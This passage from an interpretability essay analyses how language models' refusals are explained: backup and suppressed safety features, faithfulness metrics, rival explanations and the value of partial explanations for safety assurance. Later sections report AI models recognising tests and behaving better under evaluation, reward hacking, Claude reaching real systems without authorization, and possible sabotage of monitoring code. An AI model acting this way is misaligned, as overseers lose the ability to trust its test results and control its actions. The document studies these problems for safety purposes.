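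A shared shift is also easier to explain than 10,000 separate ones, because it probably has a shared cause. The cause might be that the request is in Welsh, or that the model has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that tools raise the threshold for refusing could partly reflect such a shift. Someone who identified the cause could explain the change in one sentence without describing any of the 10,000 parts.

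Researchers can look for such shifts without interpreting the parts, because they can measure the total. For example, they can take the dot product of a sparse autoencoder's error vector and the refusal direction to find how much the error adds along it. If the result is near zero for ordinary requests but strongly negative for requests in Welsh, then the unexplained part matters in Welsh, and researchers should look there first. This method can miss shifts on kinds of requests that nobody thought to test, since a small total on every request in a test collection is only weak evidence about requests unlike those.

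### Backups that act only after a removal

Some parts may do nothing during a normal refusal but take over when another part fails. Suppose a main detector $m$ is 1 on a harmful request, and a backup $b$ is active only to the extent that the main one isn't:

$$b = \max(0,\, 1 - m), \qquad s = 3(m + b) - 2.$$

On a harmful request, the model refuses when $s$ is above zero. Normally $m = 1$ and $b = 0$, so $s = 1$ and the model refuses. If a researcher removes the main detector, $b$ rises to 1, so $s$ is still 1 and the removal appears to have no effect. Removing only the backup also leaves $s$ at 1. The model complies only when the researcher removes both.

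Prakash and colleagues reported such backups in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for sparse autoencoder features whose joint removal makes the models comply with harmful requests, and found 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. With these features removed, Llama gave harmful replies to about 600 of 861 requests and Gemma to about 280. Removing the same number of random active features had no such effect in Llama and affected only five requests in Gemma.

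Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, had been inactive on these requests. When the researchers removed only the active features, the number of harmful replies fell to 372 in Llama and 103 in Gemma, even though leaving the inactive ones in place should have made no difference. They concluded that removing the active features had switched the inactive ones on, which they call the hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads.

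Backups in Llama may be less common than these numbers suggest. After the removal, 74% of the silent features became active on the fixed markers around the request, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens every text. Each position in Llama can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and nothing comes before the opening marker, so its activations are the same for every request. A feature active there can't be detecting harm in a particular request. But later positions can draw on that marker, and removing features there may have disturbed the model more generally. The comparison with random features doesn't rule this out, because those features may mostly have been active elsewhere. The evidence is better for Gemma, where the silent features became active on a wider range of tokens, and strengthening some of them made the model call meditation harmful or refuse to discuss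 it.

A backup that stayed inactive didn't cause the refusal, just as a second assassin who waits in case the first one misses kills no one if the first one succeeds. But the backup helps explain why the model *would still have* refused if the main detector had failed. Woodward judges explanations by how well they cover such cases, so on his account an explanation that leaves out the backup is incomplete. Recording the refusal can't reveal this gap, because the backup has a value of zero throughout.

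### Features that something else keeps silent

A feature can also be inactive because other features suppress it. Suppose a safety feature becomes active only when its input is above 2, the request raises that input by 5, and other active features lower it by 4. The total is 1, so the feature stays off. In a recording, it looks the same as the many features unrelated to the request, but it would have been active without the suppression.

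Roughly 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive on any prompt. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for suppressed safety features among them in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They give each feature the score

$$\text{CAP} = z_\alpha \cdot z_\gamma \cdot SC.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ measures how strongly refused requests push the feature toward being active, and $z_\gamma$ how strongly other features suppress it. Both are relative to the average of the features under study. $SC$ is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers remove the feature, counting only requests on which the feature is active.

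The score can be high when two of the three values are low, although they describe it as high only when all three are high. Two below-average values multiply to a positive number, so a feature gets the same score with $z_\alpha = -2$ and $z_\gamma = -2$ as with $+2$ and $+2$. A high score therefore needs to be checked against the three values.

The experiments are more convincing than the score. The researchers tested 50 candidate features in each model. For 78% to 100% of the candidates, removing that feature alone turned a statistically significant share of refusals into compliance. For one feature, the share was 82.5%. The researchers also compared refused requests with reworded versions that asked for the same thing but that the model answered. In the reworded versions, suppression of the highest-scoring features was two to four times as strong, and the features' activity fell by up to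 80%. Strengthening the suppressing features without changing the request also made the model comply more often with related requests, but strengthening random features did not.

This fits poorly with the idea that backups are widespread. If most safety features had a working backup, removing a single one would rarely change the outcome. The two studies used different kinds of features and mostly different models, so backups may be common in some kinds of features or models and rare in others.

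Suppressed features are a bigger problem for explaining why a model complied than for explaining why it refused. Swain and Dutta chose candidates that are more active on refused requests than on harmless ones, so an ordinary recording of a refusal would include many of them. They are missing from the recording when the model answers a reworded request. Comparing that answer with the refusal can show which features became inactive, but it would miss a safety feature suppressed on both requests.

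### Which full explanations survive

Whether the argument works depends on which kind of full explanation one has in mind.

If a full explanation is a list of every contributor, the argument fails. The weights and the request together determine such a list, including backups and suppressed features, and a contributor can be on it without having been interpreted. If each item must also have a correct label, the argument describes current knowledge fairly well. But it gives no reason to think that the labeled list must stay incomplete, because the parts are finite in number and researchers are labeling them quickly.

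If a full explanation is a way to *predict refusals on any input*, running the model does this perfectly without anyone interpreting its internals. The argument is more relevant when the predictions must come from a short explanation. Such an explanation can ignore thousands of contributors if their total effect stays small compared with the margin between refusing and complying. Researchers can measure that total, but only on the inputs they try. On an untested kind of input, many contributors could each shift slightly in the same direction and together reverse the outcome. "Any input" is therefore a much harder standard than "nearly all ordinary requests", and on current evidence no short explanation meets it.

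The premise that every contributor must be included is false for *a stated contrast*. Most of what contributes to Llama's refusal of the heroin article contributes in the same way to its answer about the president's drug policy, and much of the rest has too little effect to change the outcome. The remaining parts may be few enough to manage, as the results on components suggest, though they can include features that are inactive on one of the two requests. Some contrasts may instead depend on thousands of small differences with no common cause, in which case an answer would be possible but very long.

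The argument is strongest against an account that a person can understand from beginning to end, since nobody can keep 286,000 neurons in mind. But understanding also depends on how the contributions are related. One sentence can describe ten thousand contributions that move together for one reason, while a few hundred may be too many to follow if each has its own reason. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to how a large model gets from a request to a refusal, and the answer could easily differ between steps.

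## When rival hypotheses pass the same tests

An explanation of refusal can be true even if it leaves out thousands of small contributors. However, an explanation that passes every test researchers have given it may still be false, and many other explanations may pass the same tests equally well.

Suppose a researcher thinks that Llama refuses because some part of it represents harm. Four kinds of evidence could establish this hypothesis. It should predict which requests Llama refuses, including requests the researcher didn't use to form it. Changing the part should change refusals as predicted, while changing random parts of the same size should not. Rival hypotheses that fit these results should fail some other test. Refusal directions do well on prediction, intervention and comparison with random directions, but ruling out rival hypotheses has been harder.

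### Four standard tests

| Property | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the part and see whether the behavior stops. | A backup can hide the part's role. General damage to the model can also stop the behavior, which makes an irrelevant part look necessary. |
| Sufficiency | Activate the part, or keep only that part, and see whether the behavior appears. | The part may be able to cause the behavior without normally doing so. |
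| Minimality | Check that nothing can be dropped from the explanation without making it worse. | Several different explanations may each be minimal. |
| Faithfulness | Compare the explanation's outputs or internal steps with the model's. | The score depends on how one measures it, and an average can hide failures on individual prompts. |

Arditi and colleagues call their direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". This wording suggests more than their experiments showed, because removing a safety direction leaves many refusals unrelated to safety intact, and other directions can also cause refusals.

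### One circuit, many scores

A *circuit* is a set of parts and connections that supposedly carries out one task. The best-known example in a language model is a circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary". To test a circuit like this, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name remains:

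$$\text{score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{circuit's logit for Mary} - \text{circuit's logit for John}}{\text{model's logit for Mary} - \text{model's logit for John}}.$$

The researchers who found the circuit reported a score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit with small changes to the method. They ablated connections instead of whole parts, replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, or ablated at every token position instead of selected ones. Depending on the combination, the score could be above 100% or below zero. A score below zero would mean that the circuit makes the wrong name more likely than the right one.

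The result also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name higher than the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 2 on both. Averaging these differences first gives $2 / 2.5 = 80\%$. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(50\% + 200\%)/2 = 125\%$. Neither number shows that the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found large differences between prompts in GPT-2 as well, so the circuit fits the average better than it fits many individual sentences.

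They don't think there is always one correct method, because the method partly determines the question. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true mechanism was already known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting this connection to zero removes that information and breaks the program. Replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both inputs. So the connection belongs in the circuit according to the first method but not the second.

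Similarly, in the earlier two-number example, the average harmful request extended 8.6 along the refusal direction and the average harmless one 3.6. Removing the direction sets this value to 0, which is below even the harmless average. Setting it to 3.6 instead would test whether the model still refuses a harmful request that has the average harmless value. If the two interventions gave different refusal rates, both rates would be valid, but only the second would show the effect of removing the average difference between harmful and harmless requests along this direction.

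### Tens of thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They fixed the behavior to explain and the standards an explanation had to meet, then counted the incompatible explanations that met them. Two explanations are incompatible here if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

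They used networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and combine the results.

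The researchers searched in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every subset of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. That makes 45,543 explanations.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

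The count of 85 circuits overstates their variety, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. But preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the other.

Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models might also have fewer rival explanations because they use the same neurons for many tasks, but it would be risky to count on this. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Refusal in language models may also have many valid circuits, since the ones Yu and colleagues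 found varied so much between searches of one unchanged model.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

*Causal abstraction* is the most formal way to say that a network carries out an algorithm. A researcher writes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to some of the network's activations, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

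One possible algorithm for refusal sets $H$ to 1 if the request is harmful, then refuses if $H$ is 1. A researcher runs it on a request for a bread recipe but copies in the value of $H$ from the heroin request, so the algorithm refuses. The researcher then runs Llama on the bread request and copies in the activations matched to $H$ from its run on the heroin request. If Llama also refuses, the two outputs agree for this pair of requests. The share of pairs for which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

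A popular method called *distributed alignment search* uses training to find the matching activations. It normally considers only linear matches, such as a direction in the residual stream. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

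1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would produce any given output.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
5. The network gives the right answers.

If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activations, run the algorithm on that input, and output new activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The map then does nearly all of the computation, and the network could have used any method.

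Experiments suggest that this problem arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues matched a simple algorithm for the task about John and Mary to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. With a flexible map, the match was 100% accurate even for models whose weights were still random and that couldn't do the task at all. An untrained model is therefore a valuable control, because if a method finds a "harm" variable there, finding one in Llama with the same method means very little.

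Testing on new inputs also helped show that the perfect scores reflected something closer to memorization than to a discovery about the network. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names missing from the sentences used to fit the map.

With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the tempting conclusion that the model's representations are linear. They also cite evidence that some networks represent concepts nonlinearly, though some of it comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. It is therefore reasonable to search only for directions when studying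 refusal, but this still assumes that refusal is represented linearly.

### Interventions that create a mechanism

Intervening on a direction can also mislead researchers. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that an intervention can produce exactly the predicted effect through a *dormant pathway*, which the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

Their toy network copies a number. On input $x$, its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

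$$0 \times \text{unit 1} + 2 \times \text{unit 2} + 1 \times \text{unit 3}.$$

Only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 contains the number but isn't connected to anything, and unit 2 has a strong connection but is always zero.

Now suppose a researcher suspects that the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ carries the number. To test this, they run the network on 1 and copy in the value along $v$ from a run on 5. The activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$, so the values along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$. The patched activation is

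$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1),$$

and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The experiment has worked perfectly, but the hypothesis is false. The direction gets its information from unit 1 and its influence from unit 2, and neither of them affects the output when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions should be common in the MLP layers of real models, and give examples from GPT-2. They think directions in the residual stream, such as the refusal direction, are less prone to the problem.

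#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They describe these cases as facts about how networks represent things, and say a good method should find them.

Wu and colleagues also criticized the test meant to expose illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that can't affect later layers, and the direction counts as illusory if the rest has a much smaller effect. When they applied it to unit 3, which does carry the number, the output dropped from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer. The misleading direction gives 2.6 under the same formula, slightly more than unit 3. If what is left of each direction is rescaled to length 1, both give 5. Neither version picks out the misleading direction in this network, so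 the criticism seems right.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The directions in its MLP layers gave an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, not as a convincing false discovery. Their objection weakens the claim that dormant pathways often mislead researchers, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the toy network, where the match was perfect.

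The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Someone who only wants to control the output can use a dormant pathway, but that pathway can't explain why Llama refused the heroin article, because it wasn't involved in the refusal.

#### Comparing a part with the whole

A newer proposal compares the effect of a direction with the effect of copying the entire activation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out that directions found by training often have larger effects than the whole activation that contains them. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction between two movie reviews moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole review.

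This is possible because the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up. If the whole activation changes a score by 4 and one direction changes it by 12, the rest of the activation must change it by about −8, so it normally counteracts the direction's effect. In one of the GPT-2 examples, copying the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the whole layer increased it by 8%.

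Most of the excess comes from how researchers search. Distributed alignment search usually rewards a direction for having a larger effect, without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead rewarded it for matching the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. This comparison can still miss a misleading direction, as in the three-unit network, where the misleading direction and the whole activation both give an output of 5.

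The usual refusal direction is less prone to this problem because it is a difference between average activations, not a direction trained to have a large effect. But Arditi and colleagues chose it from many such differences by comparing their effects, and Wollschläger and colleagues trained their directions to have particular effects. Copying the whole activation from a harmful request to a harmless one, at the same layer and position, would show how much of each direction's effect occurs in the model's normal processing.

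### Refusal, harm or danger?

Even if a direction really takes part in refusals, its label can be wrong. At least three labels fit the main experiments on the refusal direction:

- *harm*, whether the request is in fact harmful
- *danger*, whether the model treats the request as harmful
- *refusal*, whether the model is about to decline

On ordinary test prompts the three go together. To separate them, researchers need the model's mistakes:

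| Request | Value if the label is "harm" | Value if it is "danger" | Value if it is "refusal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful, refused | high | high | high |
| harmless, answered | low | low | low |
| harmless, refused | low | high, if the model misjudged the request | high |
| harmful, answered | high | low, if the model misjudged the request | low |

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected all four kinds for chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They averaged the activations for each of the first two rows of the table, then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the user's request, harmless requests that the model refused were closer to other harmless requests, and harmful requests that it answered were closer to other harmful ones, which is the pattern for "harm". At the last token before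 the reply, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them.

So the right label depends on where researchers measure. Arditi and colleagues focused on the tokens after the request, where the label "harm" fits badly. The label "danger" could still fit, since the model might have refused a harmless request because it misjudged the request as dangerous. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

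The researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Steering it along the direction from the end of the request changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Both directions make the model refuse harmless requests, so counting only refusals would not have revealed this difference. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

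The most telling result involves a request about making a bomb. In the example Zhao and colleagues give, adding the *refusal* direction changed the model's usual answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented danger, adding it should have made the model more certain that a bomb could cause harm, but the model in effect denied it.

This counts strongly against "danger" as the label for that direction, but it doesn't fully establish "refusal". Saying "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it. In the discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers said the outputs were mixed and the model sometimes ignored the question and declined. The direction might represent something narrower, such as starting a negative reply.

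*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar difference in a reasoning model asked to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Steering it away from compliance made it reply "I cannot assist", while steering it away from perceived harmfulness made it call the request safe.

#### Mistaken refusals in Llama

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied mistaken refusals by giving Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" The direction for these mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. Removing the harmful-request direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%. Both kinds of refusal therefore depend to some extent on that direction, which is hard to explain if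 it tracks only actual harm.

They also trained simple classifiers to tell the two kinds of refusal apart, and these were almost perfect from the first layer. But Maskey and colleagues caution that the two sets of prompts came from different sources and used different words. A classifier could therefore succeed without there being two mechanisms, for example by using the frequency of the word "translate". Experiments on labels need requests that differ only in what the labels are meant to distinguish.

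#### A fourth label

A blog post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, proposes that the direction is about grammar. Its author wrote 20 sets of four sentences that were either commands or statements and either harmful or neutral, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and a matching request about a candle. In nine models, whether a sentence was a command or a statement explained far more of the variation along the author's direction than whether it was harmful or neutral.

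This is weak evidence about the usual refusal direction, because the author derived a different one from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", averaging activations over the whole text. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless instructions, so commands were common in both groups and should largely cancel out. But the post shows how easily someone can overlook a rival label when every test prompt has the same form.

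### Can several accounts be true at once?

One reply is that explanations don't have to compete. "An MLP in layer 14 added to the refusal direction" and "the model registered that the article would be defamatory" could describe the same event at different levels. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, start from different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists don't need to decide which is the real one.

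The reply is right about many cases. It explains why a circuit of neurons and a circuit of features can both be good accounts of the same refusal. It is also why Méloux and colleagues held the goal and level of explanation fixed when they counted rival explanations. They add that someone who only needs to predict or control a model may not care how many explanations remain.

Pluralism fails when the accounts predict different things. The labels "refusal" and "danger" predict different answers when the model is asked whether a bomb could cause harm, so they aren't two levels of description for one direction. Before anyone asked that question, both labels fit the evidence, and a pluralist could have mistakenly accepted both.

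The same can happen with the heroin article. Llama might refuse because the article would defame a real person, or because the request connects a real person with hard drugs. Both accounts predict the refusal, and both predict that Llama will write a factual article about the president's education policy. The first also predicts that Llama will refuse to write a false story that the president takes bribes, but will summarize a president's own published memoir of heroin addiction. The second predicts the opposite in both cases. Testing these two requests might therefore help us choose between the accounts, however many requests we have already tested for which their predictions are the same.

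Apart from small amounts of noise, the XOR network has only four possible inputs, and every surviving explanation gives the right answer on all of them. The explanations can therefore differ only in what they imply about the network's insides, such as what would happen if someone changed one neuron. A language model has practically unlimited inputs, so two explanations of its refusals can agree on every request in a test set and still disagree about the next one a user sends.

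## How much a partial explanation is worth for safety

Several explanations of refusal may fit the same tests, but whether that matters depends on how a developer wants to use the explanation. An explanation has at least four uses, and some require interpreting much more of the model than others.

| Use | Example | What the developer has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a behavior | stopping a model from refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts | which change works, and its side effects |
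| Monitoring | flagging conversations in which a model complies with a harmful request | a signal that accompanies the failure often enough in real use |
| Finding the cause of a failure | learning why a model answered one harmful request after refusing a similar one | what made the difference in that case |
| Assurance | showing that a model will never help anyone make a nerve agent | everything that could reverse the outcome, on any input |

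A partial explanation can be enough to change a behavior, monitor it or diagnose a failure. Assurance that a model will behave safely is harder to give, because it is a claim about all inputs, including those nobody has tried, and anything the explanation leaves out could make it false.

### Acting on a sketch

In 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behavior (behavior that goes against what developers intend) had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Sonnet had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving especially well during them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference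 while the model worked. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%.

This did not require knowing how Sonnet recognizes a test. The DeepMind team wrote of the case, "Partial understanding sufficed". The 8% figure is less certain than the method's success, because subtracting a vector can also disrupt a model in other ways. The team says a core difficulty is telling reduced test awareness apart from such side effects.

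A developer who only wants to change a behavior can measure the side effects directly, and an intervention that acts through a normally dormant pathway would be acceptable if the results were good. But controlling refusal doesn't guarantee a good reply in its place, as Goel and colleagues found with disclosures of suicidal thoughts. In their study, instructions written with clinicians' help worked better than removing the refusal direction, and writing them didn't require examining the model's internals.

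Monitoring a model doesn't require knowing what causes its behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes *probes*, simple classifiers trained on activations, that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score. A probe can be useful even if the pattern it detects has no effect on the cheating, as long as the two tend to occur together.

A developer needs to know how often a probe is wrong. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, and the probe catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of good conversations. In a million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 failures and flags 9,999 good conversations. Fewer than 1% of its flags mark real failures, so the developer needs a second, more careful check.

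Anthropic used two stages in this way when it looked for cases where Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all already known to the company. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three, because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Even a perfect monitor would have missed the fourth incident if nobody had run it on that set.

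All four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The mistake explains how Claude could reach other people's systems, but not whether it still believed they were simulated. If it did believe that, better isolation might be enough to prevent a repeat; otherwise, the problem is probably in its training. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and gives them as one reason safety work now needs interpretability.

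Nanda gives a similar example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. If a model puts a serious security hole in monitoring code, it might be sabotaging the code or it might be confused, and he doesn't expect anyone to respond properly until there is a rigorous case for what happened. His team found sparse autoencoders quite good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools such as probes and steering worked better when they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

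An investigator can test a suspected cause of a failure by changing it and running the same case again. This can work even if most of the model remains uninterpreted, because the test only compares two runs. But the result may not apply to other failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the bleach advertisement and the question about Michael Batkin for quite different reasons, and the causes of its failures to refuse could be just as varied.

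### What it is worth to find nothing

Now suppose a developer searches a model for a dangerous flaw, such as a hidden condition under which it stops refusing, and finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the method was to find the flaw if it existed. Let $p$ be the probability of a flaw before the search and $d$ the chance that the method detects one. If the method never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

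$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 models have the flaw, $p$ is 10%. A method that detects 30% of flaws finds 30 of them, leaving 70 flawed models among the 970 with a clean result. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a flaw only from 10% to about 7.2%. A method that detects 95% leaves 5 flawed models among 905, or about 0.6%. With either method, a developer whose model had a clean result would report having looked and found nothing.

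In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers wrote that if their methods failed to find a problem, this would justify only a "very modest update". A drop from 10% to 7.2% in the probability of a problem fits that description. Their methods succeeded on about a quarter of prompts, which makes a detection rate near 95% hard to believe, although success on a prompt isn't the same as detecting a problem.

False alarms make a clean result even less informative. Suppose the method with 30% detection also flags 20% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models, it passes 790, of which 70 (8.9%) are flawed, and flags 210, of which 30 (14%) are flawed. Either result leaves the developer's estimate of the chance of a flaw close to the initial 10%.

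Researchers can estimate $d$ by planting flaws and seeing whether other people find them. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and had four teams investigate it. Three teams, which had the weights and the training data, found the goal. The fourth team could only send requests through the model's ordinary interface and did not find it.

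If each team had only a 37% chance of finding the flaw, all three would still succeed about 5% of the time, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. By the usual 95% standard, three successes out of three therefore can't rule out a detection rate as low as 37%, which would reduce the developer's 10% only to 6.5%. Ruling out a rate below 95% would require finding 59 planted flaws without a miss. The teams also all examined the same flaw in the same model, so they were not really independent trials.

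Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that the hidden goal came from artificial documents, which made its origin easier to discover than if it had come from many diffuse influences. Automated tests could at least provide larger samples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a tool that translates activations into text and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. They did better than agents without the tool and could succeed even without the training data.

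A developer can also combine weak methods. If three methods each detect 30% of flaws independently, a flaw escapes all of them 34% of the time, and three clean results reduce the probability of a flaw from 10% to 3.7%. Ten such methods would reduce it to 0.3%. But if all ten miss the same flaws, the probability stays at 7.2% after the first clean result. Ten behavioral tests could easily all miss the same flaw if the model recognizes them as tests. A mediocre method that examines activations might then add more than an eleventh good behavioral test.

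### Behavioral and mechanistic evidence about refusal

The simplest way to test whether a model refuses harmful requests is to send it many and count the refusals. If it refuses 3,000 out of 3,000, a developer can be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. This result is strong and requires no knowledge of the mechanism. But it still allows up to about 1,000 harmful replies per million requests, and it applies only to requests sampled in the same way as those in the test.

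People who want harmful help look for wordings that work, so developers pay people to search for failures or automate the search. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program. That work concerned the separate classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons, not Claude's own refusals, but the approach would be similar for both.

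Behavioral tests have one large advantage over any explanation because their results reflect everything that contributes to refusal, including mechanisms nobody has interpreted. Rodríguez and colleagues gave models tools, counted refusals, and found that the models refused less often than they did without tools. Nobody had predicted this from the refusal direction, although that direction had held up in many experiments on conversations.

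Mechanistic evidence is most useful where the output is misleading. Haiku answered multiple-choice questions wrongly without visibly refusing, but researchers found refusal features behind the wrong answers. Sonnet's score of 0% was also misleading about the model, although it was accurate for the tests. A mechanism can also suggest where to test next. If requests in Welsh barely move a model's activations along the refusal direction, a developer has a reason to send it a few thousand harmful requests in Welsh. Little is lost if the explanation is wrong, because the test will show whether Welsh is a problem.

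Using a mechanism in place of a test is much riskier. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety. They treat the idea that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing its underlying representations only as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions. They recommend validating internal indicators before using them to measure safety. They are hardly more trusting of behavioral scores, citing a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

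### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Doctors prescribe many medicines without knowing how they work. US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about its mechanism. Regulators mainly look for trial evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. By the same reasoning, a developer could release a model because it refuses reliably in tests, and leave the mechanism to later research.

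This is a good argument against requiring a full explanation before anyone may use a model. But trials are better evidence about drugs than tests are about models, partly because no one is trying to make lithium fail. Antibiotics are a closer comparison, because bacteria evolve resistance and a drug that did well in trials can stop working. People who try to get around a model's refusals can adapt much faster than bacteria, and they can share what they find.

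Trials also provide little evidence about people unlike those who took part. Companies sold thalidomide from 1957 as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness without properly testing it in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. US regulators approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict rules to prevent its use in pregnancy. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it causes the defects until 2010. Doctors could use the drug fairly safely without knowing the mechanism because they knew it was dangerous in pregnancy. This is not very reassuring for language models, because their conditions of use change so fast. Developers release new models every few months and keep connecting them to new tools, and any of these changes could expose a danger that earlier tests missed, as pregnancy did with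 thalidomide.

Models can also recognize tests. Patients' expectations can affect a trial, so doctors give some of them a placebo and don't tell anyone who received what. Researchers tried to do the same for Sonnet by subtracting test awareness from its activations. This required access to the model's internals, as did finding out whether a model had recognized a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such cases while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and checked them with independent methods. Drug regulators don't need such methods, because a liver behaves the same way in a trial as outside one.

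### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

The best argument for full reverse-engineering is that nothing else seems able to provide assurance. Tests cover only the inputs people try, and a monitor catches only what it was built to catch. Someone who understood every part of a model and how the parts interact could in principle predict its behavior in untested situations, and would not be fooled by a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

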